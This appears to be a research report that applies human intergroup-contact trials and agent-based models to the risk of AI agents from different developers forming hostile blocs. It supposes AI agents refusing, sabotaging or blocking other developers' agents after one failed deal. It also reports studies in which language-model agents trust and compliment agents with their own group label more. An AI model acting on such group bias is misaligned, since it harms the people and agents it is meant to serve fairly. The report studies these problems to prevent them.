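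The likely reason is publication bias, because researchers and journals prefer to publish statistically significant results. Suppose contact really reduces prejudice by 0.1 SD, and many teams each test it on 100 people, half of whom have contact. In trials that small, chance typically shifts the result by about 0.2 SD, so an estimate must reach about 0.39 SD to be significant. About 7 percent of the trials will reach that threshold, and their estimates will average 0.48 SD. If nobody publishes the rest, contact will seem nearly five times as effective as it is. With 2,000 people per trial, about 61 percent of the trials will be significant, and their estimates will average 0.13 SD.

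Researchers can also inflate an effect by choosing which of a trial's outcomes to emphasize. If contact does nothing, someone who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^10), and can build the paper around it. Preregistration makes this harder because researchers publicly name their main outcomes before they see any results. It also leaves a public record of trials that are never published in a journal.

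Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched three public registries, found 53 suitable experiments, and obtained results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08 SD on the outcomes that researchers had named in advance, which is like raising the share of people who would accept an outsider as a colleague from 50 to 54 percent. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13 SD compared with no programme. Smaller trials no longer had larger effects, which suggests that Lowe's method removed most of the bias.

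*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard 2026) covered a broader set of trials, including ones that weren't preregistered, as long as people met in person. The average effect across 61 papers was 0.29 SD, but only 0.15 SD among the preregistered ones. Correcting the full set for selective reporting lowered the average to 0.24 SD with one method and 0.17 SD with another.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect (SD) | Preregistered trials only (SD) |
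|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, few of them randomised | 0.43 | – |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomised trials | 0.39 | 0.02 (three trials) |
| Lowe | 41 randomised trials | – | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 for combined programmes |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised trials | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Preregistration explains only part of the gap between the last two reviews. Lowe reanalysed 13 trials from an earlier version of Clochard's review and found an average effect of 0.04 SD, compared with Clochard's 0.12. They seem to differ mainly in which outcomes they counted. Lowe's rule for choosing outcomes leaves less room for choice after the fact, so about 0.1 SD is the safer estimate, although 0.15 is quite possible.

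Effects also vary widely around the average. Lowe's model predicts that about three-quarters of new programmes would do some good, and that 95 percent would have effects between −0.2 and 0.35 standard deviations.

Better conditions and longer contact do not reliably produce effects near the top of that range. In-person trials that met all of Allport's conditions and lasted at least four hours had an average effect of about 0.05 SD. In one Norwegian trial, researchers randomly assigned soldiers to rooms for eight weeks of boot camp. The soldiers had equal rank, shared tasks and officers who insisted on cooperation. Those who lived with ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic afterwards, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers randomised school seating charts, which gave pupils several hundred hours beside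 a classmate from another ethnic group. The trial included more than two thousand pupils but detected no effect on discrimination or friendships.

### Teammates and opponents

In a trial with cricket leagues in India, Lowe randomly assigned men to teams drawn from one caste (a hereditary social group) or several, and also randomised which teams they played. The numbers of teammates and opponents each player had from other castes were therefore random.

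Men who played on a team with men from other castes treated those castes much better afterwards. Those whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50 percent more other-caste players for a future match. Playing against other castes seemed to have the opposite effect, but the estimates were imprecise and Lowe had not preregistered that comparison.

Lowe also paid players on some teams for the team's performance and players on other teams for their own, which gave those teammates a reason to compete with each other. Contact helped about as much either way. A shared goal may therefore be enough even when teammates also have a reason to compete, which is encouraging for agents with different principals.

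People who compete against each other do not always become hostile. Mousa's *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* reports an experiment with 42 amateur Christian football teams in northern Iraq. The Islamic State (ISIS) had driven the players from their homes in 2014, and many Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa randomly assigned each team three extra players, either Muslims or fellow Christians, for a two-month league.

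Matches between all-Christian and mixed teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches. Players on the all-Christian teams, who met Muslims in the league only as opponents, did not become more prejudiced. One possible reason is that football has rules and a referee, whereas the staff at Robbers Cave had let one side cheat.

Lowe's review describes a factory trial in West Bengal that suggests why cooperation might help. The economist Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that also included Muslims. Mixing lowered productivity on assembly-line work, where each worker constantly depended on the others, but not on tasks that needed little coordination. However, the Hindu workers' attitudes towards Muslims generally improved only on the assembly-line work. If this pattern is common, an operator cannot reduce hostility between agents by having them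 work alongside each other on separate tasks, and may have to accept some lost output at first.

Surprisingly, given these trials, Clochard found that across the 61 papers, contact had smaller effects where the participants had more of a common goal. Clochard had online raters read descriptions of the trials and score, from 0 to 100, how fully each one met several conditions, including common goals. A ten-point higher score for common goals was associated with an effect about 0.07 SD smaller.

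This is a correlation, and Clochard warns against treating it as causal. Trials with more of a common goal also differed in setting, participants and many other ways. Researchers might have written up trials without common goals only when the effects were large, although the pattern held when Clochard checked for this. The results were also less consistent when Clochard or ChatGPT did the scoring.

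The scores ranged only from 43 to 86, so none of the trials came close to open rivalry. Moving from rivalry to a moderately shared goal could help a great deal even if sharing the goal more fully adds nothing. Lowe's cricket trial is better evidence on whether cooperation helps, because it compared teammates with opponents and assigned them at random.

### Attitudes and behaviour

In Mousa's leagues, having Muslim teammates changed Christians' behavior more than their attitudes. Compared with Christians on all-Christian teams, they were 13 percentage points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season, 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later.

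Convenience may explain part of that last figure, since a man whose team already includes Muslims only has to turn up. But 15 percent of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood, which takes some effort.

The same men were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslims for Christians' suffering as much as before. The only attitude that clearly changed was a more abstract one. They agreed more with statements about national unity, by 0.43 SD, especially the view that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

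Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, also found a change in behaviour without a change in prejudice. They recruited 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a riot-prone Nigerian city, and randomly assigned each man to a 16-week computer course in a mixed class, the same course in a class of his own religion, or no course. Four to six weeks after the course ended, the men played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give away.

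Prejudice had not changed, but men from the mixed classes discriminated less in the game than men from the same-religion classes. Scacco and Warren compared both groups with men who had taken no course and found that this difference arose mostly because the same-religion classes had increased discrimination, not because the mixed classes had reduced it.

The same-religion classes increased favouritism but do not seem to have made anyone more hostile. The men in them gave more to everybody, but the increase was larger for people of their own religion. To use invented numbers, a man might have given 3 coins to an insider and 2 to an outsider without the course, and 5 and 3 after it. The gap doubles, but the outsider also receives more.

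In the five trials where Lowe could check, spending time with one's own group had little average effect on relations with outsiders (0.03 SD, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.13). Even so, tests of mixed teams of AI agents should include agents that have not worked in a team. Otherwise, mixed teams could look good only because the single-developer teams had become more partial to their own.

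A Lebanese trial that Lowe reviews found the opposite pattern. After a 12-week support programme, young people from mixed Lebanese and Syrian classes expressed less prejudice than those from separate classes. But those from mixed classes were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, mainly because fewer of the Lebanese came. The researchers suspect that the Lebanese participants had had enough contact for a while.

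The two reviews disagree about whether behaviour or attitudes change more. Lowe found that effects were almost 0.1 SD smaller on choices with real consequences than on survey answers in the same trials. Clochard found slightly larger effects on behaviour. Neither attitudes nor behaviour seems to be a reliable stand-in for the other. An operator worried about hostile blocs should therefore look at what agents do, since refusals and sabotage are what harm outsiders.

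### People met and strangers

No one meets most members of a large group, so contact can prevent a split between large groups only if it also reduces hostility toward members people haven't met.

After the football season, Mousa tested in three ways whether the goodwill carried over outside the league. The players received an invitation to a social evening with Muslim players and their families, and an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car. They could also donate a dollar to either a Christian organisation or a neutral charity. Having had Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to any of these choices. The sportsmanship vote was for players on other teams, so goodwill did spread beyond teammates, but apparently not far beyond the league.

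Part of the explanation may be that the tests outside the league required more effort. Driving to Mosul takes time, fuel and some nerve, unlike casting a vote. In an exploratory analysis, Mousa found that men on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers. This is only tentative evidence that an unusually good experience might extend tolerance to people outside the league.

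The cricket trial had similar results. Men on mixed-caste teams made friends and traded with men from other castes who had not been on their team, but these effects were weaker, and Lowe found no evidence that they extended beyond the village.

A few of the trials in Lowe's review measured outcomes concerning both the people participants met and the out-group in general. Within these trials, the effect was 0.14 to 0.2 SD smaller for the out-group in general. Clochard also found a somewhat smaller, though still clearly positive, effect on attitudes towards the whole group. These results are less hopeful than Pettigrew and Tropp's older figures, in which the two effects were nearly equal.

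Meeting more outsiders might help. In another trial that Lowe describes, Hindus worked either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Those who kept one partner formed stronger social and economic ties, but only those who met several changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how people behaved towards Muslims they had not met.

More contact can also make people less interested in strangers from the other group. At two-week youth camps in West Bengal, researchers put boys in teams that were either half Muslim or one-fifth Muslim. Boys with more teammates from the other religion were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to play with a stranger of that religion, and Hindus accounted for this result. Yet boys who attended a camp had better relations with the other religion than boys who stayed home, and their new friendships lasted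 at least a year. The researchers partly attribute this improvement to lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation.

Goodwill toward one outsider may not be a good reason for goodwill toward every stranger. Lowe points out that people who see outsiders as all alike read too much into what one of them does. For such people, the most useful lesson of contact may be to stop judging the whole group by one member. The simulations by Montrey and Shultz support the same approach for software. A Claude agent that has worked well with one DeepSeek agent should give the next one a fair chance without assuming that it will be just as good.

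Contact might also affect people in a community who do not take part in it. Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, tested this in Nigeria, where farmers and herders often clash over land. In ten communities, committees from both groups had about $27,000 to spend on local projects such as wells. The programme lasted 18 months and included public forums and training in mediation. People in these communities reported better attitudes towards the other group and felt safer than people in five communities without the programme, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. Most residents had not taken part, so they were probably responding to what they saw and heard of their neighbours' cooperation. The study covered only 15 communities, and the programme combined contact with funding and training, so it is hard to tell how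 much of the improvement was due to contact.

### Contact by text

AI agents mostly meet through text, so online chats between people are a closer comparison than cricket. In Lowe's review, the seven online trials also had effects about 0.25 SD larger than the in-person ones. In six of the seven, people exchanged only written messages, and six of the seven involved supporters of rival political parties.

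In a trial by Rossiter and Carlson, some Americans chatted online with a supporter of the other party about the 2020 election, while others wrote an essay about it on their own. Three days later, those who had chatted were 0.36 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than those who had written essays. This is a large effect for a single conversation. But the essay writers had not talked to anyone, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on the partner supporting the other party.

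A Mexican trial by Greene and colleagues shows that the rules of an online meeting can affect how long its benefits last. Supporters of rival parties spent ten minutes answering trivia questions together and discussing whether people value friendship or professional success more. To vary the partners' status, the researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards their reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both groups became more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only in pairs with equal status.

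Lowe suggests several reasons why online contact might work better. Typing to an outsider may cause less anxiety than meeting one. Researchers may also have more control over what happens online and hold participants' attention better. Or participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, in which case some of the advantage is not real. No trial has yet settled this by randomly assigning people to meet either online or in person.

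The content of a conversation may matter more than who takes part in it. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had canvassers, some of them transgender, talk to residents about either transgender people or recycling. Conversations that encouraged residents to take a transgender person's perspective increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and later trials found about half that. Lowe reanalysed the data and found that meeting a transgender canvasser had an effect of about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and no reliable effect after that. If something similar holds for agents, a platform could gain more by structuring what they exchange than by arranging extra meetings.

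### When contact goes badly

Most of these trials set out to make contact pleasant, but ordinary meetings sometimes end in an insult or a broken promise. In their meta-analysis *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (2024), Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues found that bad contact affects people's views of the out-group more than good contact does. According to Durham University's summary of their work, *New research on negative social contact* (2024), the harm from bad contact can far outweigh the benefit from good contact.

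How much this matters depends on how often meetings go wrong. If one bad meeting does as much harm as *r* good meetings do good, contact improves relations on balance only if the share of bad meetings is below

1/(1 + *r*).

If a bad meeting has twice the effect of a good one, contact does more harm than good once more than a third of meetings go badly. If it has nine times the effect, the threshold is a tenth.

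Organised contact programmes rarely seem to do harm. Only 8 of the 209 outcomes in Clochard's review were significantly negative. But researchers had planned and supervised those programmes, often very carefully. Mousa kept Muslims to about a quarter of each mixed squad so that the Christians would feel less threatened. She also recruited only Muslims whom ISIS had displaced too, so that no player would have to share a team with a possible ISIS collaborator. Groups in open conflict that meet without such precautions will probably have more bad encounters.

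Paolini and colleagues found that bad contact outweighed good contact most where people had the opportunity and motivation to avoid outsiders. One plausible reason is that people who can avoid outsiders never have the good meetings that might change their minds. Suppose one meeting in ten goes badly, and everyone stops dealing with outsiders after their first bad one. Within ten meetings, 65 percent of people will have stopped (1 − 0.9^10). A platform would create the same problem if it let an agent block all of a developer's agents after one failed deal. Blocking only the agent that failed would protect the other agent nearly as well, unless the failure came from the underlying model.

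Some evidence also suggests that very good meetings can narrow the gap between the effects of good and bad contact. *Differential effects of positive versus negative contact* reports three small experiments in which students worked on a joint task with someone who posed as a member of another student group and gave them feedback. Making good feedback better changed attitudes to the group more than making bad feedback worse did. A survey of almost 3,000 White and Asian British people supported this finding. So a mildly unpleasant meeting may do nearly as much damage as a very unpleasant one, while a very good meeting improves attitudes noticeably more than a polite one. For an operator, this favours a few well-designed joint tasks over many routine exchanges, because each exchange is another chance for something to go wrong.

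## Whether more mixing prevents a split

An operator can raise the out-group interaction rate just by changing how it matches agents, which is easier than designing a good joint task for every pair. More mixing was nearly enough in the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, where prejudice stayed rare when agents had almost all their meetings with outsiders. Other models are less encouraging, and studies of people who suddenly found themselves living or travelling beside outsiders have inconsistent results.

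### When outsiders pay more but are riskier

Agents may avoid outsiders even when dealing with them yields more on average. Stewart, McCarty and Bryson (2018), in *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, modelled agents that choose how often to deal with insiders and outsiders, and that tend to copy whoever is doing well. They assumed that successful deals with outsiders yield more because outsiders know different things, but that these deals fail more often because people coordinate less well with outsiders. Dealing with an insider always yields 0.5. Dealing with an outsider yields 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.6.

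An agent that wanted the highest average payoff would always choose outsiders, but agents often need to reach a minimum. A shop has to cover its rent, and an AI agent may have a job that pays only if it finishes every part. The table shows how often an agent with two dealings reaches its minimum.

| Points needed | Two insiders | One of each | Two outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
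| 1 | 100% | 60% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 60% | 36% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 36% |

An agent that needs 1 point always gets it from two insiders. With two outsiders, it falls short only if both deals fail, which happens 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). With one of each, it falls short 40 percent of the time, so moderate mixing is the worst choice here. An agent with plenty of savings needs nothing from these deals and can choose outsiders for their higher average return. As its savings shrink, it does better to deal only with insiders. Once it is so poor that insiders cannot provide enough, it has to gamble on outsiders.

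Stewart and colleagues found the same pattern when each agent had five interactions and payoffs dropped steeply below a threshold. As the economy in the model declined, agents switched from interacting with outsiders to interacting with members of their own group. The groups were not competing for anything, so hard times can divide groups without the conflict of interests that Sherif's theory requires.

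In another version, outsiders could refuse to deal. If they accept only half of all approaches, approaching one succeeds 30 percent of the time and yields 0.3 on average, well below the average from approaching an insider. Here, outsiders must accept more than five-sixths of approaches to be the better choice on average. Agents that had withdrawn during a decline therefore stayed withdrawn after the economy recovered, although all of them would have gained by switching back together. Inequality had a similar effect. When a tenth of the population grew richer and the rest poorer, the poorer agents withdrew, and withdrawal spread to everyone and persisted after inequality fell.

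Whether an operator should make such agents mix depends on why they avoid each other. If times are good again and each agent is only waiting for the others, a rule that sends everyone to outsiders at once would help them all. If they cannot absorb the loss from a failed deal, the same rule would cause more failures. For that case, Stewart and colleagues suggest spreading the risk. If many agents pooled their earnings from outsiders, each would get close to 0.6 per dealing with little risk, which is better than 0.5. But an agent has less reason to choose its partners carefully when others share its losses.

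In the model, practice with outsiders never makes later deals safer, so it leaves out one likely benefit of mixing. The evidence on people is also thin. Across the three US presidential elections from 2008 to 2016, supporters of the two main parties disliked each other more in states with more unequal incomes. That fits the model, but states differ in many other ways, and Stewart and colleagues think that division and economic damage can each cause the other.

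### When differences drive agents apart

Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, studied opinions rather than payoffs. Each of their 100 agents has a position between 0 and 1 on a political issue. Two settings matter most:

- Exposure is the distance at which the chance of interacting halves. With an exposure of 0.1, two agents that are 0.1 apart interact on half of the occasions when they could, and two that are 0.3 apart on an eighth.
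- Tolerance is the largest difference that agents find attractive. When an agent interacts with another within this distance, it moves a quarter of the way towards it. If the other agent is further off, it moves the same fraction of the distance away.

With a tolerance of 0.15, for example, an agent at 0.4 that interacts with one at 0.5 moves closer, to 0.425. If it instead interacts with one at 0.1, it moves away, to 0.475.

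More exposure can do harm in this model because it adds more meetings with distant agents than with near ones, and distant agents also cause bigger moves. The next table shows the calculation for a tolerance of 0.25. Its averages include occasions when two agents could have interacted but did not.

| Other agent | Move if they interact | Average move, exposure 0.1 | Average move, exposure 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
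| 0.1 away | 0.025 closer | 0.013 closer | 0.020 closer |
| 0.3 away | 0.075 further | 0.009 further | 0.038 further |

Tripling exposure increases the pull of the near agent by about 60 percent but quadruples the push from the distant one, making the push stronger than the pull.

In the simulations, tolerance usually determined the outcome. Very tolerant populations converged on one position, and intolerant ones split between the two extremes at all but the lowest exposures. At intermediate tolerance, the outcome depended on exposure. With a tolerance of 0.3, a moderate majority lasted a long time if exposure was 0.1 or less, but the population quickly moved to the extremes if exposure was 0.15 or more.

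Axelrod and colleagues think this helps explain why contact sometimes reduces hostility and sometimes increases it. They say it increased hostility when Boston desegregated its schools in the 1970s. This is a reasonable explanation of the failures, but tolerance never changes in the model, and supporters of contact say that contact works by making people more tolerant. The model therefore cannot show how often contact fails. It is also unclear how often people move away from views they dislike. Researchers have seen this in the US Senate and on social media, but it does not always appear in experiments where people discuss an issue or exchange opinions.

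Polarization was about half as high when agents spent just 1 percent of their turns moving back towards their starting positions instead of meeting anyone. At 4 percent or more, it rarely rose much above its initial level. An AI agent whose prompt repeats the same instructions every session may be pulled back in a similar way. That would keep it from drifting to an extreme, but it would also keep two developers' agents far apart if they started far apart.

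### Two camps without any group bias

Thorough mixing also failed to prevent a split in a model of agents that learn from each other. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that discuss yes-or-no questions. Each agent has its own opinions and keeps an estimate of how far it can trust every other agent. At each step, the program picks a question, a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker gives its opinion, and the listener then updates two things:

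- Its opinion. If it trusts the speaker, it moves towards the speaker's view. If it distrusts the speaker, it moves the opposite way.
- Its trust. If it agrees with what it heard, it trusts the speaker more. If it disagrees, it trusts the speaker less.

A message is surprising when the listener disagrees with someone it trusts or agrees with someone it distrusts. The listener then mostly changes either its opinion or its trust in the speaker, whichever it was less sure of. For example, a listener that is confident in its opinion starts to doubt a trusted speaker who disagrees.

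Caticha and colleagues derived this rule as the best way for one listener to learn from one unreliable speaker. When a whole population uses it, two agents that happen to agree come to trust each other, so they learn from each other and agree more often. Two that happen to disagree come to distrust each other. Each then treats the other's opinion as evidence for the opposite, so they disagree more often.

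Caticha and colleagues ran the model eight times with 400 agents that started with random opinions and levels of trust. The agents ended up in two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side. Group labels played no part, and each agent had listened to every other about 500 times. Agents were matched at random, so if the camps were roughly equal in size, about half of all meetings were between opponents. The researchers did not try a lower rate of such meetings for comparison, so the result shows only that random matching is not enough to prevent a split, not that mixing caused it.

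The agents also never found out who was right. On a platform, an agent can often run another's code and see whether it works, so it could base its trust on accuracy as well as agreement. That should weaken the feedback wherever results are easy to check.

Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent one of two meaningless labels and made some of the agents biased. The strength of the bias is how much a biased listener overestimates its agreement with speakers who share its label and underestimates its agreement with the rest. (A negative strength does the reverse.) The prevalence is the share of agents that have the bias. Depending on these two numbers, the population ended up in one of four states:

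| Bias | Whom agents trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak, or in very few agents | Their own camp, whatever its members' labels | Opposed between the camps |
| Positive and in most agents | Those with their own label | Opposed between the labels |
| Strong and positive, but with many unbiased agents | Mostly those with their own label | Divided, but not by label |
| Negative and in many agents | Those with the other label | No coherent camps |

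By testing agents one at a time, an operator could measure how strongly each one is biased but could not tell which of these states a whole population would reach. Comparing the agents' opinions would not be enough either, because when only some agents are strongly biased, the two labeled groups distrust each other without systematically disagreeing about anything.

Camps did not form, however, when enough agents overestimated their agreement with everybody, whatever the label. Trust spread and the population reached a consensus, though agents that trust everyone can all adopt the same mistake. In both this model and the one by Axelrod and colleagues, how agents respond to disagreement strongly affects whether they split, even when they meet often.

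Caticha and colleagues also checked whether a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, updates in the way their rule predicts. To test opinions, they gave the model six invented records about a question, such as which of two canal locks opened first, and told it how often another analyst had been right. They measured how much further evidence it took to reverse the model's answer, with and without the analyst's view. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 95 percent of 550 measurements. To test trust, they asked the model how likely another agent's judgement was to be sound, before and after that agent agreed or disagreed with it. Its trust moved in the predicted direction in 86 percent of 712 measurements. These are good matches, but they come from one model making isolated judgements. Caticha and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether a population of language-model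 agents would form the same camps.

### Spanish speakers on a Boston railway platform

People can react badly to outsiders they never speak to. Green's *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters* describes a trial that the political scientist Ryan Enos published in 2014. Enos chose nine railway stations in mostly white suburbs of Boston, where on average about 4 percent of residents were Hispanic. At each station, he randomly chose one of two rush-hour trains that left at similar times. For ten working days, a pair of native Spanish speakers waited on the platform for that train. They did not know the study's purpose, and nobody told them whether to talk to the other passengers.

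Commuters had answered a survey beforehand, and half answered it again after three days and the other half after ten. Those who had shared a platform with the Spanish speakers became more likely to want immigration reduced and less likely to want illegal immigrants without criminal records to stay. They also moved slightly towards making English the official language, which most commuters already favoured. The reaction was stronger among people who waited on the platform than in the full sample, which included people who waited in their cars. The commuters did not become more conservative in general.

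After ten days the reaction was weaker but still in the same direction. Enos took this as a sign that people were getting used to the newcomers. He told The Daily Free Press, a Boston student newspaper, that attitudes might soften further if people got to know each other as individuals. The trial ended too early to show whether the reaction would have disappeared, and its estimates are not very precise because it covered only 18 trains.

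The first three days look like the model in which distant agents repel each other, but agents with a fixed tolerance would have kept moving apart over the following week, and these did not. The nearest equivalent on a platform for AI agents is probably a shared chat, where agents see other developers' agents at work but have no dealings with them.

### Many small groups or a few large ones

In the 1980s, the Indonesian government mixed ethnic groups on a much larger scale, resettling two million migrants in hundreds of new communities. In *Unity in Diversity* (2019), Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues compared how well these communities integrated, based on whether families spoke the national language at home, whether people married across ethnic lines and what names they gave their children.

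People integrated better in communities with many small groups than in those with a few large ones, where they became more attached to their own ethnicity. Trust-related measures such as social capital, the provision of public goods and ethnic conflict followed a similar pattern. All these effects were weaker where the groups lived in separate neighbourhoods, which suggests that everyday contact between neighbours was at least partly responsible.

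In most of the models, having more groups gives better results. In Montrey and Shultz's simulation, it limited the damage from one mistaken refusal. Whitaker and colleagues found that it helped to reverse prejudice, but only when 90 percent of meetings were with outsiders. Having more groups may help people for different reasons, however. A family in a small ethnic group can seldom find everything it needs within the group, including husbands and wives, and it needs a common language to deal with outsiders.

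The Indonesian result also does not separate the number of groups from the out-group interaction rate. Random mixing brings more out-group meetings when there are more groups, so the communities with many small groups probably had more contact between groups. Whitaker and colleagues varied the two separately in a simulation.

Either way, the finding is a concern for AI platforms, because a few companies may well supply most of the agents. It does not cover every uneven mix, though. For example, it does not cover the 90–10 split that worried Whitaker and colleagues, because that split has only one large group.

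The evidence on separation is less consistent. *Intergroup attitudes and contact between Spanish and immigrant-background adolescents*, a network study, cites work by Laurence and colleagues in which a larger out-group was associated with worse attitudes only in more segregated communities. In those communities, a growing out-group seemed more threatening, and contact with it got worse. In Indonesia, by contrast, living in separate neighbourhoods reduced the harm from having a few large groups. The two studies measured different things in different countries, so neither settles whether an operator should keep large groups apart.

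### Where models and human evidence agree and conflict

| Question | Models | People | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more meetings with outsiders help? | Yes in Whitaker and colleagues, if nearly all meetings are with outsiders. No in Axelrod and colleagues, if tolerance is middling | Organised contact helps a little. Sharing a platform made commuters less welcoming at first | Mixed in both |
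| Are many small groups better than a few large ones? | Usually, though in one model only with a very high rate | Yes in Bazzi and colleagues | Agree |
| Do hard times divide groups? | Yes in Stewart and colleagues, and the division lasts | More unequal US states have more dislike between parties | Agree, but the human evidence is weak |
| Does a bad reaction to outsiders last? | Yes, if tolerance is fixed | It weakened within ten working days in Boston | Conflict |
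| Does one outsider's behaviour change how others fare? | Strongly, if agents keep one tally for a whole group | Goodwill towards people met carries over only weakly | Conflict |
| Does it matter whether outsiders are teammates or opponents? | Most models have only one kind of meeting | Yes in Lowe's cricket trial | Models leave it out |

The conflicting evidence on how far people generalise from one outsider's behaviour matters most in practice. If agents generalise as weakly as people did in the field trials, one failed deal is less likely to set off a chain of refusals, but one good deal will also do little to help the next outsider. The trials mostly measured good experiences, and people may well generalise more from bad ones.

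### Why a rate in a model is not contact in a trial

Some of these conflicts may arise only because the two literatures measure different things. In a model, the rate is the share of an agent's meetings that are with outsiders. A trial adds some contact to a life that otherwise stays the same. Suppose somebody has 100 meetings a week, two of them with outsiders, and then joins a mixed team that adds ten more such meetings. The rate rises from 2 percent to about 11 percent. In Whitaker and colleagues' model, prejudice stayed low only when the rate was above about 80 percent, so the result of such a trial neither refutes nor confirms the model.

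The trials also mostly arranged pleasant contact, whereas an operator that only makes agents meet more often gets more ordinary meetings, including bad ones. *Ethnic Diversity, Inter-group Attitudes and Countervailing Pathways*, a study of British neighbourhoods and workplaces, found that diversity affects attitudes through both positive and negative contact, which have opposing effects.

More mixing may only amplify the effect that meetings between agents already have. If bad meetings outweigh good ones, doubling the number of meetings could roughly double the harm, so an operator should find out how meetings usually go before adding more.

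Making contact more likely is also different from making it happen. Clochard left out two randomised trials for this reason. One raised people's chances of being recruited for work abroad, and the other raised their chances of interacting with diverse squadrons. Such trials measure an average effect that includes people whose contact did not change. If a new matching rule raises the share of agents that work with an outsider from 20 to 60 percent, and working with one reduces bias by 0.1 SD, the average reduction across all agents is only 0.04 SD.

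Perhaps the largest difference between the trials and the models is that most trials give contact to some people while everyone around them carries on as before, whereas a model can change the rule for a whole population. In Stewart and colleagues' model, an agent that turns to outsiders on its own loses if they keep refusing it, but all the agents gain if they do so together. A trial on a few members of such a population would make mixing look useless or harmful. A trial can also make mixing look safer than it is, because a few dozen pairs cannot reveal a wave of refusals that starts only when large groups meet.

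Operators of AI platforms could run a better test by setting up twenty separate copies of the same market, randomly assigning half to an out-group interaction rate of 20 percent and half to 60 percent, and keeping the tasks, records and payoffs the same. Comparing whole markets would show whether the rate itself affects how often blocs form. If blocs formed in only about one market in ten, though, twenty copies would be too few to detect a difference between the two groups.

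## What makes AI agents favour their own group

An operator should find out whether agents favour their own group, and if so why, before it sets up joint tasks or new matching rules. If a visible label is the cause, hiding developers' names might be enough. If agents copy the favouritism they see around them, their first few meetings matter more.

One likely source of this bias is the text that models learn from. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models each write 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", then used a classifier to label them positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". Across these 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the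 odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are". In human writing from the web, the corresponding figures were 68 and 70 percent.

Training can increase or reduce this bias. When Hu and colleagues trained some older models further on posts by American partisans, the figures rose to 361 and 550 percent. When they repeated this with just GPT-2, after removing the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts, the model ended up about as biased as it had started, or less. Models that developers had trained on people's preferences also tended to be less biased than the raw models they were built from. So developers can probably reduce the bias, but writing an unkind sentence about an unspecified "they" is very different from refusing to work with another agent.

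### Friendlier to insiders, but no nastier to outsiders

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) studied how agents treat each other over many meetings. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired an agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, propose an alliance, stay neutral, criticise the partner or gossip about somebody else.

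Every agent also had a trust score for each of the others, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and cooperation raised it by 0.2. Fixed rules updated the scores, but the agents could see their own scores when they chose what to do.

Lee ran this 20 times per condition with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Agents trusted insiders and outsiders about equally when the labels were hidden, but agents on every model ended up trusting insiders more when the labels were visible. The gap ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. The labels initially appeared up to 21 times in each prompt. Reducing them to two mentions, one for the agent's own group and one for its partner's, still produced 34 to 80 percent of the effect.

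When the agents could see the labels, they were less friendly to outsiders but did not criticise or gossip more. LLaMA agents, for example, gave compliments in about 85 percent of their turns whether or not they could see the labels, but when they could, they complimented insiders about 12 percentage points more often than outsiders.

An operator who only counts compliments might miss this. Suppose such agents have 100 meetings with insiders and 100 with outsiders. Without labels, they give 85 compliments to each group. With labels, they give 91 to insiders and 79 to outsiders. The total is 170 either way, so the operator has to record who received each compliment to detect the change.

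When labels were visible, the agents cited them in 7 to 30 percent of their stated reasons, depending on the model. In one example, a Qwen3 agent decided to stay neutral because the two agents were "from rival groups", although the prompt had not described the groups as rivals.

### How much the simulation's rules add

The trust gaps depend on both the models' choices and the rules that converted those choices into trust. An average meeting with an insider created between 0.011 and 0.054 more trust than one with an outsider, and this difference measures the choices more directly. For most models, the final gap was nearly twice as large, mainly because each pair of agents met two or three times (500 turns spread over 190 possible pairs). If compliments and cooperation had added half as much trust, similar behaviour would have produced roughly half the gap.

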